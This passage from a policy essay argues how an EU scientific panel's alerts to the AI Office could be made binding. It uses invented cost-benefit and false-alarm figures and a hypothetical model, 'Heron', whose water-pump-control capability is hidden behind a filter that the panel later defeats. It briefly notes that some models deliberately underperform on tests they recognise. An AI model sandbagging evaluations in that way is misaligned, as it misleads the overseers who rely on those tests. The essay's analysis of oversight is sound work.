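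Irreversible harm justifies an exception. If a company plans to let anyone download a model from next Friday, a delay of a few weeks might be reasonable even before the tests are complete, because the AI Office cannot recall the copies afterwards. The EU's scientific advisers and ethics group also want stronger testing for deployments that are difficult to reverse.

### When a mandatory response is worth its cost

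The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A simple rule helps to show how much evidence each response needs. A mandatory response is worth its cost if:

p × e × L > c

- **p** is the chance that the risk is real.
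- **e** is the share of the loss that the response would prevent, beyond what people would have done anyway.
- **L** is the loss if the risk is real and nobody responds.
- **c** is the cost of responding, including the cost to customers who lose a useful product.

To estimate p, suppose the panel examines 1,000 models, of which 3% are dangerous. It flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones.

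| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Only 24 of the 121 alerts, about 20%, are right. The panel is fairly accurate, but there are so many safe models that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If the panel caught every dangerous model, 24% of its alerts would be right. If it instead cut its error rate on safe models from 10% to 2%, 55% would be right. Checking suspected dangers a second time would therefore improve the accuracy of the alerts more than searching harder for new dangers.

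Now suppose a dangerous model would cause €500 million of harm over the next year. The costs and effects here are invented too:

| Response | Share of loss prevented | Expected benefit | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reply with reasons | 2% | €2 million | €0.2 million | Yes |
| Evaluation | 40% | €40 million | €3 million | Yes |
| Safety duties for a year | 60% | €60 million | €20 million | Yes |
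| Ban for a year | 90% | €90 million | €150 million | No |

A compulsory reply prevents some harm because officials who have to write down their reasons will sometimes notice that those reasons are bad. Four out of five replies will concern safe models, but writing a letter takes little effort. Bans would be wrong just as often, and each mistaken ban would deprive people of a useful product for a year.

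The ban becomes worthwhile once p is above one third (150 ÷ (0.9 × 500)). An evaluation could provide evidence that p is that high. Suppose it confirms the danger in 90% of the dangerous models the panel flagged and wrongly reports danger in 5% of the safe ones. About 22 dangerous models and five safe ones would then fail, so a failing model would have about an 82% chance of being dangerous. Banning it would have an expected benefit of about €370 million.

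When several responses pass the test, the AI Office should also compare their net benefits. If a ban cost only €80 million, it would pass at p = 20%, but its net benefit would be €10 million, compared with €40 million for safety duties.

A very large possible loss can change the answer. If the harm were €50 billion, a ban would have an expected benefit of €9 billion even with p at 20%. But nobody has good data on such losses, so people who want a ban can justify it by choosing a large enough number. A short pause is easier to defend. At €150 million a year, four weeks off the market would cost about €12 million and give the office time to test the model.

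### One alert under three designs

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron on 12 April 2027. Training Heron took 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the AI Act's threshold, so the company has no systemic-risk duties. On 3 May the panel sends a complete alert that Heron can take over water pumps. The panel is right, but the company has told the AI Office that a filter blocks such requests, and the office believes the company.

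| Date in 2027 | Present qualified alert | Act-or-explain alert | Alert with provisional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May | | | Safety duties take effect |
| 17 May | The office closes the alert without giving reasons | The office declines to act and cites the filter | |
| 7 June | | The panel gets past the filter, rejects the explanation and informs the European Parliament | The company cites the filter in its rebuttal |
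| 14 June | | The office demands the company's test results | The panel shows that the filter fails |
| 21 June | | | The office confirms the duties |
| 12 July | | The Commission puts Heron in the systemic-risk class, and safety duties take effect | |

With the present alert, the panel may never learn that the office relied on the filter. It could send another alert but would have to guess what evidence might persuade the office. Act or explain gives the panel a specific claim to test. The office could still refuse after the panel disproves the claim, but it would then have to defend that refusal to the Parliament.

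In this example, provisional duties protect the public nine weeks sooner than act or explain, but they burden companies whose models are safe. If one alert in five is right, four companies with safe models face six weeks of duties for each dangerous model the panel catches. At about €400,000 a week each, that costs the four companies €9.6 million in total. The dangerous model's provider pays another €3.6 million for the extra nine weeks. Using the earlier figures, those nine weeks of duties would prevent about €52 million of harm, which exceeds the total cost of roughly €13 million.

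That result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the duties prevented only 10% of the harm, the benefit would be about €9 million and the policy would lose money. The duties require a provider to assess and reduce the risk, which may not stop an attack on the first day. Lawmakers could reduce false alarms by requiring a two-thirds panel vote for any alert that triggers provisional duties, as the ESRB does for recommendations.

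A duty to give reasons would be easier to adopt than provisional duties. The Commission could probably add it by amending its own 2025 regulation on the panel, whereas provisional duties would almost certainly require a change to the AI Act itself.

If the AI Office agreed with the panel from the start, all three designs could work quickly. The choice between them matters mainly when the office is reluctant or too busy to act.

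### Objections to borrowing from the ESRB

Housing risk builds up over years, but Mehta estimates that AI capabilities change over weeks to quarters, which leaves supervisors little time for judgment. AI also has no equivalent of a central bank, which can lend money to stop a panic after other safeguards fail. An alert system should therefore require addressees to answer, as the ESRB does, but on a shorter timetable. In the Heron example, the office must explain itself within two weeks.

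Short deadlines don't help much, however, if the institutions aren't ready. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its own full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not announce the panel's members until June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months there were no experts to send an alert.

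Critics can also point out that the ESRB writes to public bodies, many of which have a vote on its board, whereas AI providers are competing companies. An AI company that adds a costly safeguard may lose customers to a rival that does not, while a central bank does not risk going out of business by tightening mortgage rules. The company's lawyers will also write any explanation with a possible lawsuit in mind.

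This is a good reason not to rely on act-or-explain recommendations for providers. The AI Office should have the duty to explain, and providers should have binding duties that apply equally to their rivals. Before it sends an alert, the panel could check whether other companies' models have the same capability. Mehta wants a central body to look for such patterns, for example when the same method of getting round safeguards works on models from two or more companies. The AI Office has no vote on the panel, so it may be less committed to the panel's requests than central banks are to the ESRB's. Lawmakers should not expect compliance to match the ESRB's rate of about 98%.

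The lack of agreed indicators is a harder problem. Housing experts can compare house prices with incomes across many countries and decades. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), work on how AI models could cause catastrophes is still at an early stage, and benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Mehta notes that some models can also deliberately do badly on tests they recognise.

An alert does not always need an index, though. If experts watch a model take over a simulated water pump, they have direct evidence of the capability, even if they disagree about how fast AI is advancing. Financial indicators are imperfect too. The usual measure for capital buffers, credit relative to the size of the economy, does not distinguish a dangerous boom from healthy growth. Mehta argues that it is still useful because authorities must publicly justify their decisions against a common standard.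 A rough indicator can also justify requiring an explanation, but it is too weak to trigger a ban. Mehta also admits that untested measures of AI risk could give people false assurance, which is a reason not to let safety duties lapse just because a score has improved.

Officials may start to ignore alerts if most are wrong, and with 97 false alarms among 121 alerts, they would have some justification. The panel could require a second test before it issues an alert. If the two tests together flagged 60% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones, the panel would send about 37 alerts, and nearly half would be right. But it would miss 12 dangerous models instead of six. A better compromise is to keep formal alerts for well-supported dangers and pass weaker suspicions to the office informally, as the panel did with its questions about OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The panel could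 also publish how many of its past alerts proved correct, so that officials would know how seriously to take new ones.

Finally, a duty to explain may produce standard paragraphs that lawyers reuse for every alert. Martino Lena describes a similar weakness in the AI Act's code of practice, which lets providers decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much to justify. She proposes a public list, controlled by the AI Office, of the safety judgments that providers make, such as when to stop testing. Each provider would have to state its choice on each one, so that officials could compare companies and spot unusual choices.

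The panel could apply the same idea to the AI Office by ending each alert with a few specific questions. It could ask which test showed that the filter works, who ran it, and how many attacks got through, rather than whether Heron's risks are under control. The office could still answer poorly, but it would find it harder to copy the answer from its last reply. If it left a question blank, the law could treat the alert as unanswered and require an evaluation.
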